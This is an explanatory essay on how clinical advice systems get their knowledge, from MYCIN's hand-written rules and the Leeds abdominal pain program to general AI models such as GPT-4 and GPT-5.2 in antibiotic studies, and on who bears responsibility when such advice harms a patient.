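# From expert systems to general AI models: who is responsible for harm in a particular setting

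## Expert systems, general models and three meanings of responsibility

An expert system is a computer program that reasons about a narrow field using explicit specialist knowledge, usually if-then rules. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and the technique boomed in the 1980s. A general model, also called a foundation model or general-purpose AI model, is a model trained on broad data and used for many purposes. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Both can give advice that used to come from a trained person, for instance in a hospital or a school.

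To foresee harm from bad advice, people need to know about the field and the place where the advice will be used. Expert systems and general AI models get that knowledge from different people. Researchers have given both the task of choosing an antibiotic for a patient who has just come into hospital with a serious infection, which makes the difference easy to follow. The laboratory usually needs a day or more to identify the bacteria, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long. So the doctor makes an informed guess about which bacteria are likely, which drugs still kill them and what this patient can tolerate. The infection goes untreated if the guess is too narrow, and resistant bacteria spread if doctors habitually guess too broadly.

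### Antibiotic advice from an expert system

MYCIN, a program that a Stanford University group developed in the 1970s, based this advice on about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* prints several of them in English. According to one, if an unidentified organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. The rule gives that conclusion a strength of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1.

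The doctor typed answers to the program's questions about the patient, the cultures and any drugs already in use. The program used these answers to list the organisms worth treating, then looked up the drugs for each and ranked them. It treated drugs as equal if their chances of working were within 0.05 of each other, and broke the tie with a score from one to ten supplied by the project's medical experts. For *Pseudomonas*, one of the bacteria on the program's list, three drugs tied at 0.96 and gentamicin came first on the experts' score. Further rules then removed any drug unsuitable for this patient.

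All of this knowledge came from identifiable sources. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues list the experience of infectious disease specialists, cases from the medical literature and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals. Somebody then had to turn this knowledge into rules. People in the field came to call that person a knowledge engineer, someone who draws knowledge out of a specialist and writes it in a form the program can use.

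Members of the project also ran the tests. The best known test used ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists and three less senior people each prescribed from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members. Ten cases is a small sample, and the raters were comparing the prescriptions with their own opinions. The summaries allowed them to judge the medicine but not how the program would fit into a working ward.

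Hardly anyone was using MYCIN on patients. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as operating in a research setting and wrote that routine clinical use would require further evaluation. Three years later, the meningitis study still left open MYCIN's effect on patients, its cost and its legal implications.

### The same advice from a general model

Fifty years later, a hospital can start instead with a model that already produces plausible medical advice but contains nothing specific to that hospital. *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model* (Morales, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes an antibiotic assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo. The team, from the hospital, a São Paulo company called Munai and two universities, added the hospital's own antibiotic guide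 but did not write out the rules of pharmacology.

They cut the guide into 249 short passages and converted each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a doctor types a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction, and passes them to GPT-4 with instructions for answering. Twenty physicians tested the software in a trial with ten simulated cases. It retrieved the correct protocol 83% of the time, and the median score on a usability questionnaire was 82 out of 100. Finding the right part of the guide is a good start, but it doesn't show that a patient would have got the right drug.

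In *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), a team in Bucharest, ran 493 past admissions through OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in February 2026, in under seventeen minutes. They supplied the local knowledge by including in each request a summary of the hospital's laboratory data, which showed the bacteria found on its wards and the drugs that still worked on them. The team reasoned that a general-purpose model lacks this knowledge, which doctors pick up by working at the hospital.

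The model's choices broke the team's rules against unjustified broad-spectrum drugs in 4.9% of admissions, compared with 17.0% for the doctors' choices. The team, which wrote those rules itself, cautions that a model working from a tidy summary may default to guideline-like choices, while the doctor may have seen something at the bedside that was never recorded. In five admissions the model recommended no antibiotic where the doctors had given one. No doctor saw the model's advice, so nobody knows what effect it would have had. Every request included the local summary, so the result does not show how much the summary helped.

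### The chain from model maker to patient

The São Paulo assistant follows the usual division of labour for general models. A model maker trains and releases the model. An integrator builds a product on someone else's model. A deployer, such as a hospital or school, uses the system on real people. The affected person is whoever bears the consequences, in this case a patient who had no part in any of those decisions.

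Different authors use the same words to mean different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle, while the EU's AI Act uses it for the organisation at the end (European Commission, *Article 3*).

| Role | In São Paulo | In the EU's AI Act | In Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | OpenAI | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Developer |
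| Integrator | Munai, with the hospital | Downstream provider | Deployer |
| Deployer | The hospital | Deployer | User |
| Affected person | A patient (the trial had only simulated ones) | Affected person | Recipient |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A hospital that builds an assistant on another company's model is both integrator and deployer. Under the Act, a firm that builds a product on its own model still counts as a downstream provider. At Stanford, one group built the reasoning program, wrote the rules and organised the tests. The chain can also be short. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who asks a chatbot about their own fever has no deployer between them and the chatbot's supplier.

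### Domain knowledge and contextual knowledge

Two of MYCIN's rules show a distinction that matters for what follows. One was against giving tetracycline to young children, because their bones and teeth are still developing. This is as true in Bucharest as in California, and it is an example of domain knowledge, meaning what specialists in a field know wherever they work.

The other is the *Pseudomonas* rule, which gives gentamicin a value of 0.96. Shortliffe explains that this was the probability that a *Pseudomonas* isolated at Stanford Hospital would respond to the drug in a laboratory test, and that it came from Stanford's microbiology laboratory. This is contextual knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is true of one setting, including its users, records, routines and resources, and what happens there after an error.

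The two rules look alike on the page. The second reads as a statement about *Pseudomonas* and doesn't mention Stanford. Shortliffe pointed out that another hospital could easily substitute its own figures. But if a hospital didn't know it had to, the program would have recommended gentamicin based on Stanford's bacteria, without showing an error message.

The São Paulo team saw the same risk in general models, whose broad training data may not reflect one hospital's infections or prescribing habits. The review *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance* reports some direct evidence of this risk, from a test that compared six general models' answers to invented cases with the guidelines of four countries. The models prescribed antibiotics with 88% to 100% accuracy but followed national guidelines less reliably, especially Norway's.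 General practitioners did not follow the guidelines perfectly either, as 58% to 92% of their prescriptions complied. The line between the two kinds of knowledge is a matter of degree. A national guideline falls somewhere between them, since every doctor in Norway should know Norway's guideline but a specialist in Texas has no reason to.

A general model may also lack the necessary domain knowledge. Across twelve studies in the review *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, agreement between language models and specialists averaged only about 50%, though the models tested included some as old as GPT-4.

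Resistance rates are contextual knowledge that is easy to share, because a laboratory can export them as a table. Much other contextual knowledge isn't in any table, such as which drugs the pharmacy can supply at three in the morning, or whether anyone rereads the prescription when the culture result comes back. Antonie and colleagues concede that their summary left out tacit knowledge, bedside cues and informal institutional memory, yet how soon somebody catches a wrong suggestion depends on this kind of knowledge. In a school, it is domain knowledge that pupils often lose minus signs in algebra, but contextual knowledge that a particular class missed the lessons on negative numbers because its teacher was ill. One of the teacher's colleagues may be the only person who knows about the missed lessons.

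### Three meanings of "responsible"

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show the different meanings of "responsible". Johnson reprints it in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because it was his duty. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. A court then held him legally responsible for the loss of life and property. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) apply Hart's distinctions to AI in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They treat moral blame as a further sense, which requires that the person had a real choice and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

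Suppose a hospital runs an antibiotic assistant whose resistance table is two years out of date. The assistant suggests a drug that no longer works there, a junior doctor accepts the suggestion, and the patient suffers lasting damage.

Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory for identifying who caused the harm. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The stale table and the doctor's acceptance both meet it, and the integrator's decision to ship a product that gave no warning about old data probably does too. The model maker may also be in the set. Causation applies to nearly everyone here, so it cannot settle much by itself.

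Who had the duty to prevent the harm depends on who was supposed to keep the table current, and quite possibly nobody was. Porter and colleagues propose that a fair duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable for the person who holds it and not conflict with that person's other duties. A duty to check each suggestion against the latest laboratory figures would not be achievable for a junior doctor on a busy night. Giving the job to the hospital's pharmacists, with time set aside for it, might meet these conditions.

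Responsibility can mean legal liability to pay for harm. In common-law countries, a patient who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Under other rules, an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. A contract between a hospital and an integrator creates duties between those two but, with very limited exceptions, none towards the patient.

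The sources seem to disagree about whether someone can owe money for a harm they did not cause. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their work, allows that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The two positions are compatible if someone's act must have caused the harm but the payer can be someone else, as when a hospital pays for harm its doctor caused.

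The software cannot pay damages, because no legal system treats it as a legal person. In medicine, the worry is that the person closest to it will have to pay instead. Porter and colleagues call a clinician a "liability sink" when she absorbs the liability for a faulty system because she is the easiest person to sue. They accept that she may deserve part of the blame, but object to her carrying all of it when she had the least say in how the system came to be used there.

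Reed and colleagues make a related argument based on what each party knows. Model makers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them. The organisation using the system understands the use but may never hear about those limitations, so no one in the chain knows everything relevant. Placing every obligation on one party would therefore make it answer for things it could neither know about nor control. Microsoft, which sells AI services, helped to fund this work, but the conclusion does not obviously favour suppliers. Reed and colleagues want regulation to reach suppliers while leaving the regulated user primarily responsible.

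### A short timeline

People disagree about which program was the first expert system. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, names DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, notes that many people would name MYCIN. Of the six famous early systems that Shadbolt described, including DENDRAL and MYCIN, four never passed the prototype stage.

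Researchers then removed the medical knowledge from MYCIN and kept the reasoning software, leaving a "shell" to which other people could add their own rules. Shells multiplied in the 1980s, as Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1981 and Britain's £350 million Alvey programme prompted a surge in public funding. By 1987 a typical successful British system diagnosed faults in one piece of equipment, had fewer than a hundred rules and ran on a personal computer.

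King recounts that biology and chemistry moved from hand-written rules to statistical learning from large datasets during the 1990s and 2000s. Medicine made a similar move. By the 2010s, hospitals were buying predictive models, such as sepsis early-warning systems, from vendors who had trained them on patient records, often from other hospitals. Each model performed one task, and a new task generally required retraining.

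General models reached hospitals in the 2020s. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*, they differ from the earlier classifiers in that they take in and produce ordinary text, the newest also handle images, and people can adapt them to a task with prompts and added documents, without retraining. A hospital could now put its resistance figures in the prompt, rather than in the rules as at Stanford.

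## How knowledge engineers turned specialists' judgement into rules

Writing MYCIN's rules took long conversations between a specialist in infectious disease, who knew which bacteria to suspect, and a knowledge engineer, who knew how the program would use a rule. Neither had the other's knowledge. *Knowledge Engineering* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes these conversations. In the early years the engineer was Shortliffe, who was also training as a doctor, so he and the specialists probably understood each other better than most later pairs did.

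### Keeping knowledge out of the code

The Stanford group had learned from DENDRAL, its earlier chemistry program, how awkward it is to write knowledge directly into a program's code. DENDRAL's first version had a function called WEIGHT that returned 12 when given C, for carbon. The function covered several common elements, and the group had to rewrite it whenever they needed to add an element or isotope. Computer memory was scarce, so the group included only the facts the program seemed likely to need, and they kept finding missing facts when they tried new test cases. They then moved such facts into tables that the code could look up, so adding an element required only a new entry.

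MYCIN applied the same idea to medical judgement. Its rules were stored in a knowledge base, and separate software, the inference engine, selected which ones to apply. The engine started with a question, such as the identity of an organism, and found the rules that could answer it. It then checked each rule's conditions in turn, using what the doctor had already typed or, failing that, other rules. If those didn't settle a condition, it prompted the doctor for the information. Programmers call this backward chaining because the engine works back from a possible conclusion to the evidence for it.

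This separation made knowledge easier to collect, though less so than Buchanan and Shortliffe had hoped. Changing a rule became simple, but deciding what the rule should be remained a harder problem.

### Agreeing on the concepts

The hardest part was for the specialist and the engineer to agree, before writing any rules, on what the program would reason about, what to call those things and how they were related. Specialists simplify when they explain their field to a newcomer, and the simplified vocabulary is usually too coarse for difficult cases. So the engineer had to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions, and the specialist learned the consequences of stating a fact in one form rather than another.

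In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore describe how this stage went in two later projects. The specialists were not used to describing exactly what they knew, and the engineers knew little about the field and struggled to find comparisons with MYCIN. Over the first weeks they chose a small part of the field to start with, as the MYCIN project had done with bacterial infections of the blood. They then settled what advice the program should give, which factors mattered and which conclusions depended on which others.

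The knowledge engineers and the specialist agreed that CLOT, a program that diagnosed bleeding disorders, should estimate the type of defect from the patient's symptoms and history, estimate it again from laboratory tests, and make a detailed diagnosis only if the two estimates matched. Bennett and Engelmore found that without such a plan the specialist typically produced "a confused and unusable web of facts".

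### The six-step loop

Once the MYCIN team had a satisfactory set of concepts, the specialist and the engineer worked through a cycle:

1. The specialist tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns one or more old cases to see whether the program still handles them.
4. If an old case has gone wrong, the engineer discusses it with the specialist and they return to step 1.
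5. If the old cases are fine, the specialist tries the program on new ones until a problem appears.
6. If a substantial number of new cases produce no problem, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

One rule's conclusion could be another rule's condition, so a change made for one patient could alter the advice for another. The group therefore kept an indexed library of old cases and reran them in batches overnight. The software recorded every difference in the advice, and the engineer reviewed the differences for errors the new rules had introduced.

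The engineers spent much of their time on work outside this cycle, especially in the early years. They had to rewrite the program when a specialist suggested a kind of knowledge it couldn't yet handle, and they spent many hours trying to understand how the specialists thought about diagnosis and treatment in general.

### From a sentence to a rule and back

Buchanan and Shortliffe reproduce the full session in which an engineer entered one rule into the 1974 version of MYCIN. The rule concerns *Bacteroides*, a group of bacteria that live in the gut. The engineer typed the command for a new rule, and the program named it RULE200 and prompted for its conditions one at a time. The engineer gave four, in something close to ordinary English: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), it came from the blood, and the doctor thinks it entered through the gastrointestinal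 tract. The engineer then entered the conclusion, that the organism is probably a bacteroides, and rated its certainty as 9 on a scale of one to ten.

The program then translated the rule into LISP, the language the group had used to write MYCIN. It turned the conditions into tests of one attribute each. "Gram-negative rod" combines two attributes, a staining result and a shape, so the program split it and the four conditions became five. In the notation that Bennett and Engelmore print for later rules, the test of shape would look something like (SAME CNTXT MORPH ROD), which checks whether the organism under discussion has the shape "rod".

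Finally, the program turned the LISP version back into English and printed it for the engineer, who typed YES to approve it. Under the rule, if the culture came from the blood and the organism is a gram-negative, anaerobic rod that entered through the gut, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)" that the organism is bacteroides.

The program translated the rule twice so that the engineer could approve the version it had stored. If it had mistranslated "gram-negative rod", the printed version would have shown the mistake. But this check confirmed only that the program had translated the sentence correctly. The word "probably" had become 9 and then 0.9, and no step compared that number with what had happened to real patients.

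### Combining uncertain evidence

The 0.9 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's measure of how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion. Often several rules supported the same conclusion, and the program had to combine them. For two positive certainty factors, x and y, it used the formula

x + y(1 − x)

Suppose one rule supports a conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.6 and another supports it with 0.5. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 below complete certainty, and the second closes half of that gap, bringing the total to 0.8. The order of the rules does not matter, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8. A third rule with a factor of 0.5 would bring the total to 0.9. Each supporting rule raises the certainty, but the total never passes 1.

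The program also gave a rule less weight when its conditions were uncertain, multiplying the rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. If the doctor were 0.8 certain that the bacteria had entered through the gut, and sure of everything else, RULE200 would contribute 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called the scheme "ad-hoc but simple". He led the line of Stanford research that produced DENDRAL and MYCIN, and he cared less about the scheme's rigour than about whether specialists found it natural. That is reasonable if the specialists must correct the rules. However, the formula treats every rule as separate evidence, so if two rules rest on the same laboratory finding, the program counts that finding twice.

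The specialists found it hard to choose certainty factors. Some first wanted to see existing rules with similar conditions or conclusions, so that they could judge whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker. A certainty factor was therefore partly a ranking against other rules. The 0.96 for gentamicin came from measurements in Stanford's laboratory, but a doctor who saw 0.9 and 0.96 on the screen could not have told that only the 0.9 was a specialist's judgement.

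A specialist sometimes had to understand how a new rule would affect the whole consultation before she could write it. This, along with the need to compare rules, contradicted what Buchanan and Shortliffe had first assumed, which was that a specialist could write a rule without looking at the others or knowing how the engine used the rules and combined the certainties.

### Finding the faulty rule

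When a specialist disagreed with MYCIN's diagnosis, one of its several hundred rules might be wrong. The program's explanation facility let her find the bad rule by asking questions, without having to read LISP.

Feigenbaum gives an example in which the program prompts the user to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and the program displays its reasoning. It has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. Under rule 37, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. The user then asks HOW the program reached its conclusion about oxygen, and the program displays rule 27, which had given 0.8 for that conclusion and 0.2 for an organism that grows only without oxygen. The user can also ask why the program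 ruled out streptococcus. The program then shows that the relevant rule requires a round organism, which this one was not.

Each HOW question takes the specialist one step further back in the program's reasoning. If she accepts rule 37 but rejects the conclusion about oxygen, she needs to check only rule 27 and the facts it used.

Feigenbaum asserted that without explanations, users would not have accepted MYCIN at all and the specialists would have contributed much less. Very few doctors used MYCIN, so there is little evidence about acceptance. The claim about specialists is easier to believe, because step 5 of the loop required them to say what had gone wrong.

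A companion program called TEIRESIAS, from Randall Davis's doctoral research, led the specialist back from a disputed diagnosis to the point where she thought the reasoning had failed. It then helped her correct or add a rule and reran the case. It also compared new rules with the usual pattern of existing ones and suggested what might be missing. Buchanan and Shortliffe judged the experiment highly successful, although the infectious disease specialists never routinely used the whole program.

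Explanations can expose a bad rule only in a case that somebody has run, so the group added checks that didn't require running one. The software compared each new or changed rule with existing rules on the same subject. It reported a contradiction if two rules had the same conditions but conflicting conclusions. It also reported when one rule's conditions were a subset of another's. Suppose someone added a rule that had all of RULE200's conditions except the route of entry and supported bacteroides with a certainty of 0.7. Every case that satisfied RULE200 would also satisfy the new rule, and the formula would raise the certainty from 0.9 to 0.97 without any new evidence. The software left the specialist to decide what to do about such pairs.

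Another small program counted how often each rule succeeded. Some rules never did, however often the engine tried them. Sometimes the engineer had copied the conditions incorrectly. In other cases the rule described a rare situation that no test case contained, and the group left it unchanged because much of a specialist's skill lies in knowing about rare situations. Other rules always succeeded, occasionally in cases where they should have failed.

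A rule set could pass all these checks and still give bad advice, or give good advice despite containing contradictions. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* cites a study of five expert systems in actual use that worked despite numerous logical anomalies, apparently because daily use never triggered the faulty logic. A system's good record in one hospital therefore depended partly on which patients the hospital treated.

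### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum called acquiring specialist knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems. He had concluded from a decade of work that a program's ability came mainly from its knowledge, and only secondarily from the power of its reasoning method. The same reasoning engine could serve many programs, but each new field needed its own knowledge, and specialists could not simply hand theirs over. Feigenbaum thought a specialist "knows more than he is aware of knowing". He argued that medical internships and doctoral training resemble apprenticeships because textbooks leave out so much of what a master of the craft knows. But he thought a patient second person could uncover this private knowledge by working through many specific problems with the specialist.

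The group made EMYCIN, a shell that kept MYCIN's inference engine, explanation facility and tools for entering and checking rules. A team could reuse these by adding knowledge from another field. Feigenbaum describes an early case, PUFF, and Bennett and Engelmore describe two more.

| Program | What it advised on | Who supplied the knowledge | Rules | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | Lung disorders, from breathing tests | A lung physiologist at a San Francisco medical centre | 55 | Under 50 hours with the specialist and under 20 person-weeks for the engineers |
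| SACON | How to set up a simulation of a structure such as an aircraft wing | A specialist in the simulation software | 170 | About two person-months for the specialist and as much again to write and test the rules |
| CLOT | Bleeding disorders | A third-year medical student | 63 | About 60 person-hours over three days |

PUFF's rules came from 100 carefully chosen cases. On 150 others, its diagnoses agreed with a specialist's roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how closely the severity had to match. SACON was a harder test of the engine because it had nothing to do with medicine. The engine worked well, and MYCIN's medical origins showed mainly in the wording of the questions and advice.

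Bennett and Engelmore made the most progress on SACON by "playing EMYCIN" with the specialist. The engineer acted as the inference engine and asked for a rule that would establish some conclusion, then for rules that would establish each of that rule's conditions, and so on. The specialist learned how the program reasoned and so could suggest better rules.

SACON took about four hours per rule and CLOT about one. EMYCIN's tools had improved between the two projects, which explains some of the difference. But CLOT's knowledge came from a student, and its rules had received less scrutiny than SACON's because no experienced doctor had yet refined them. Bennett and Engelmore hoped that a physician could now add the difficult details more quickly, but had not been able to test this.

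Larger systems took far more work. *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that R1, the Digital Equipment Corporation's program for configuring computers, grew from a prototype of about 750 rules to about 3,500, which took more than 50 person-years. Buchanan and Shortliffe later admitted that they had underestimated the intellectual effort of building a good knowledge base. They had also found it easier to build tools for the engineer than for the specialist.

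With EMYCIN, the people who maintained the engine no longer had to know anything about the field it would be used in. They could improve its explanations or its checks without knowing what a blood clot was, and only the team that wrote the rules could judge whether the advice made sense.

### How close the work was to users

Knowledge engineers worked closely with specialists, but the specialists were not usually the people who would receive the advice. SACON was for engineers who lacked the year of experience that the simulation software demanded, and its knowledge came from someone with that experience. CLOT was for physicians treating a bleeding patient, and its builders discussed the clinical setting with a student on the first of their three days. In MYCIN's six-step loop, the specialist both proposed the rules and judged the results. Other users could leave comments for the engineers,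 but no step required a ward doctor to try the program.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did extended fieldwork among people who built expert systems. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she argued that they used the word "work" very selectively. They systematically left out parts of their own work when they described it, and they were just as selective when they studied the specialists' work.

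Bennett and Engelmore's figures contain a small example of this habit. They state that their estimate of the effort behind SACON leaves out meetings, formulating the problem, demonstrations and writing reports. That is a sensible way to work out the effort each rule took, but a similar description of a hospital doctor's job would leave out the phone call to the laboratory and the conversation at the change of shift, which are often how a doctor finds out that a prescription is wrong.

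*Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay by Roy for an MIT course, summarises Forsythe's findings about the interviews. The engineers relied on what specialists told them and did not go to the workplace to compare it with what the specialists did. Most systems drew on a single specialist, whom the engineers treated as representative of the whole field. An interview brings out what a person can consciously put into words, and the engineers tended to neglect common sense and tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot state. They also assumed that everything useful was in the specialist's head, whereas social scientists would expect some of it to be in how an organisation arranges its work.

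Forsythe connected these omissions with a failure the builders already knew about. They said that expert systems would "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning that a program could perform well inside its narrow field and fail abruptly just beyond it. The builders regarded this as a technical problem, but Forsythe argued that their unexamined assumptions were also to blame, because these had shaped what they put into the knowledge base.

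The cliff has other explanations. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik point out that MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases without any model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. A doctor can reason from physiology about an unfamiliar case, but MYCIN could not. Roy thinks that Forsythe focused too much on knowledge engineers and too little on their tools. People who must write everything as rules will come to think of knowledge as rules, and other AI researchers of the time accepted that any way of representing knowledge leaves something out.

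These explanations are compatible with hers. Fieldwork can show what the engineers failed to ask, but not how much better the program would have been if they had asked. To measure that, someone would have to build the system twice, once with workplace observation and once without, and compare the two.

James Fleck responded to Forsythe in *Knowing Engineers?*, and she replied in *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology* (STS stands for science and technology studies). They disagreed partly about how she wrote about the engineers. A reader's summary on AcaWiki of *Studying Those Who Study Us*, the book that reprints both pieces, describes her in this exchange as "an unabashedly critical scholar" and suggests that Fleck's claims about her writing may have prompted some of her later work. Her critical stance doesn't make her description of the interviews wrong, and some of the builders' own recollections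 support it.

William Clancey belonged to the knowledge engineering research community from 1974 to 1987. In *The Conceptual Nature of Knowledge, Situations, and Activity*, Clancey (1997) recalls that he and his colleagues knew a physician knew more than their rules contained, but assumed the rest was simply more rules. On that assumption, a gap in the program was a reason to interview the physician again. Clancey came to think that much of what people know is not made of words. If so, more interviews would not have closed the gap.

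Some builders had noticed the problem before Forsythe's 1993 article. In 1986, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik advised engineers to watch specialists solve problems as well as ask them how they did it. They warned that relying on one specialist could leave blind spots or produce a system that nobody used. They gave the example of a program that interpreted measurements from oil wells, whose team discovered late in the project that the specialist behind the original rules worked in a very different style from several others in the field.

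Forsythe also wrote with Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders. Their 1989 paper, *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, described pitfalls in how engineers conducted interviews and in the ideas they brought to them. By 2014, Patel and Shortliffe's *Human-Intensive Techniques* included shadowing specialists among the methods for collecting their knowledge. Forsythe's picture therefore fits many projects of the time but not every builder, and some builders changed their minds.

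Watching specialists more closely still does not involve the program's users. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik wanted teams to identify the actual users at the start, but to let friendly ones try the program only after the prototype could handle its first test problems. They noted that these trials sometimes made the team reconsider the project's purpose. By then the team had already chosen the concepts and written many of the rules.

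### What the engineers learned and what the rules left out

The engineers learned a good deal that never became a rule. They had to learn the specialists' vocabulary and habits of thought before they could ask useful questions, and they drew on this knowledge when designing the program. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik warned that engineers sometimes came to believe they had become experts themselves.

Some teams wrote down what they had learned. The team behind Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper path in copiers, produced more than 20 closely typed pages on how such design works, with over 100 pages of appendices, before writing any code. The specialists passed the document around and corrected it. The knowledge engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following it exactly as written, and discovered steps that the specialists took but had not mentioned.

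The specialists also learned from this work. PUFF's physiologist was sometimes surprised by gaps and inconsistencies in the knowledge he had supplied. When several specialists took part, they had to settle their disagreements. Feigenbaum thought the resulting consensus might be worth more than the program.

The finished rules showed very little of this background. RULE200 has five conditions, a conclusion and the number 9. It does not record who chose that number, which patients that person had in mind or where the rule might not hold. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik observed that systems of MYCIN's type often failed to specify the limits of their knowledge. An engineer who was present might remember that a specialist had hesitated over a number, but another hospital that received only the program would have had to ask the engineer.

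Even together, the specialist and the engineer lacked some of the knowledge needed to foresee harm. The specialist knew her own hospital and the engineer knew the program, but neither had particular reason to know how another hospital would use the advice.

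## How early systems were fitted to hospitals and schools

Around 1970 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds were building a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. The program needed figures for how often each symptom occurs in each disease. The group tried both doctors' estimates and counts from the records of real patients. According to Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the program did significantly worse with the doctors' estimates, so the group went on collecting cases.

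Their program was therefore statistical, with no if-then rules and little for a knowledge engineer to do. But its numbers came from real patients in particular places, and many other hospitals later adopted it, so its record shows what each new site had to supply.

### What the Leeds program needed from its hospital

The program chose among seven explanations for the pain, including appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors never find a cause. It used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. For each disease, it multiplied the share of patients who have that disease by how often each of this patient's findings occurs in people who have it. The disease with the largest product was the most probable.

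In one Leeds series, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain. Suppose a certain finding occurs in 60% of people with appendicitis and 20% of people with non-specific pain. Among 1,000 patients in these proportions, 168 with appendicitis and 98 with non-specific pain would have the finding. If those were the only two possible diagnoses, a patient with the finding would have a 63% chance of appendicitis.

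The counts are only useful if every doctor means the same thing by "tenderness". Hasman describes how the group checked each item for differences between doctors. They dropped the items that doctors interpreted quite differently and wrote exact definitions for the rest. They printed the remaining items on a form, which a doctor filled in at the bedside. In the early years, a research assistant typed the answers into the computer.

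The group tested the program on 304 patients who came to the surgical unit of the General Infirmary at Leeds between January and December 1971. They entered what the registrar, a surgeon in the middle of training, had recorded on first seeing the patient. They did not show the surgeons the program's diagnosis, which matched the final diagnosis in 279 cases (91.8%). The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 cases (79.6%).

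The group's comparison put the program at a disadvantage. Senior doctors often arrived hours later, when the signs were clearer. The group also counted as program failures two cases whose data the doctors could not agree on and eight patients whose conditions were not on the program's list. Following the program would have led to six needless operations on patients with non-specific pain, whereas the surgeons performed more than twenty.

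No doctor had acted on the program's advice, so the test measured its accuracy and not its effect on care. The developers had also run the test themselves, in the hospital where they had built the program.

### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986), Adams, Chan and colleagues, including de Dombal, reported a much larger study of the program's effect on care in eight British hospitals. They recorded 4,075 patients before the program was introduced and 12,662 afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, diagnosed 45.6% of cases correctly in the first period and 65.3% in the second.

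Some patient outcomes also improved. Among people with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% of patients to 0.92%, but a change of that size could easily have happened by chance.

By this time the program compared each patient with a database of 6,000 patients from 13 countries instead of the hospital's own cases. The World Organisation of Gastroenterology had supplied the database. At each of the eight hospitals, doctors had to learn the form, someone had to operate a desktop computer, and someone had to follow every patient to discharge or death to find out what had been wrong.

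In cases where the team encouraged doctors to get an immediate answer from the computer, the doctors used it themselves 44.5% of the time, and a research assistant ran it in another 29.6%. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey afterwards, nearly a third complained that it took too long when they were busy, but almost all wanted it to be more widely available.

Airedale, a district hospital in West Yorkshire, recorded its use of the program over twelve years and 5,512 cases. This is good evidence that an ordinary hospital could keep such a system going, but weaker evidence about the program's effect, because much else changes in a surgical department over twelve years.

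### How much of the gain came from the program

Hospitals received the program with a form, and in some of them doctors also got regular feedback on how often they had been right. Adams and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the program, the form and the feedback in four of the eight hospitals by giving different groups of doctors different combinations. Initial accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone and to 64.8% with forms and the computer. When doctors also received feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68%.

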